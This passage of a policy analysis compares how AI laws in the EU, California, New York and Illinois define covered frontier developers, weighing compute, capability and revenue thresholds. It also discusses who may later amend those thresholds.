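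The Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay relatively small, but a definition based on dangerous capabilities would have to cover many models if many acquired those capabilities. Only a definition that compares models with one another can guarantee a short list.

The EU already combines the two approaches. It uses compute to decide which developers must notify the European Commission, then considers evidence of capability to exempt some of them from the stricter rules. This seems better than either test alone, but it can miss dangerous models below the compute threshold, because the Commission has to find out about them before it can act.

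Revenue is easier to check than compute or capability, since companies keep audited accounts. A revenue threshold also limits how many developers need a safety framework as the number of frontier models grows, because few of them are likely to earn $500 million a year. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance better than it measures danger. A new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train the most capable model in the world and sell nothing. It would have a frontier developer's basic duties but would not need a safety framework. New York's original spending test would have covered this laboratory, and it is a pity that the state dropped that test to match California.

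Legislators who set a threshold must also decide who can change it. The European Commission can itself amend the AI Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the bill that preceded SB 53 would have had a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to another analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The governor vetoed that bill, and wrote in a message the committee quotes that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". Yet legislators then removed from SB 53 a power for the Attorney General to adjust definitions by regulation, again to answer opponents.

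When officials can rewrite a definition, companies can't plan around it, as Canada's experience with AIDA showed. This is less of a problem when the statute fixes the kind of measure and lets officials change only the threshold figure. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The agencies in New York and Illinois will include any recommendations in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029. Epoch AI projects that more than 30 models will be above 10^26 by then.
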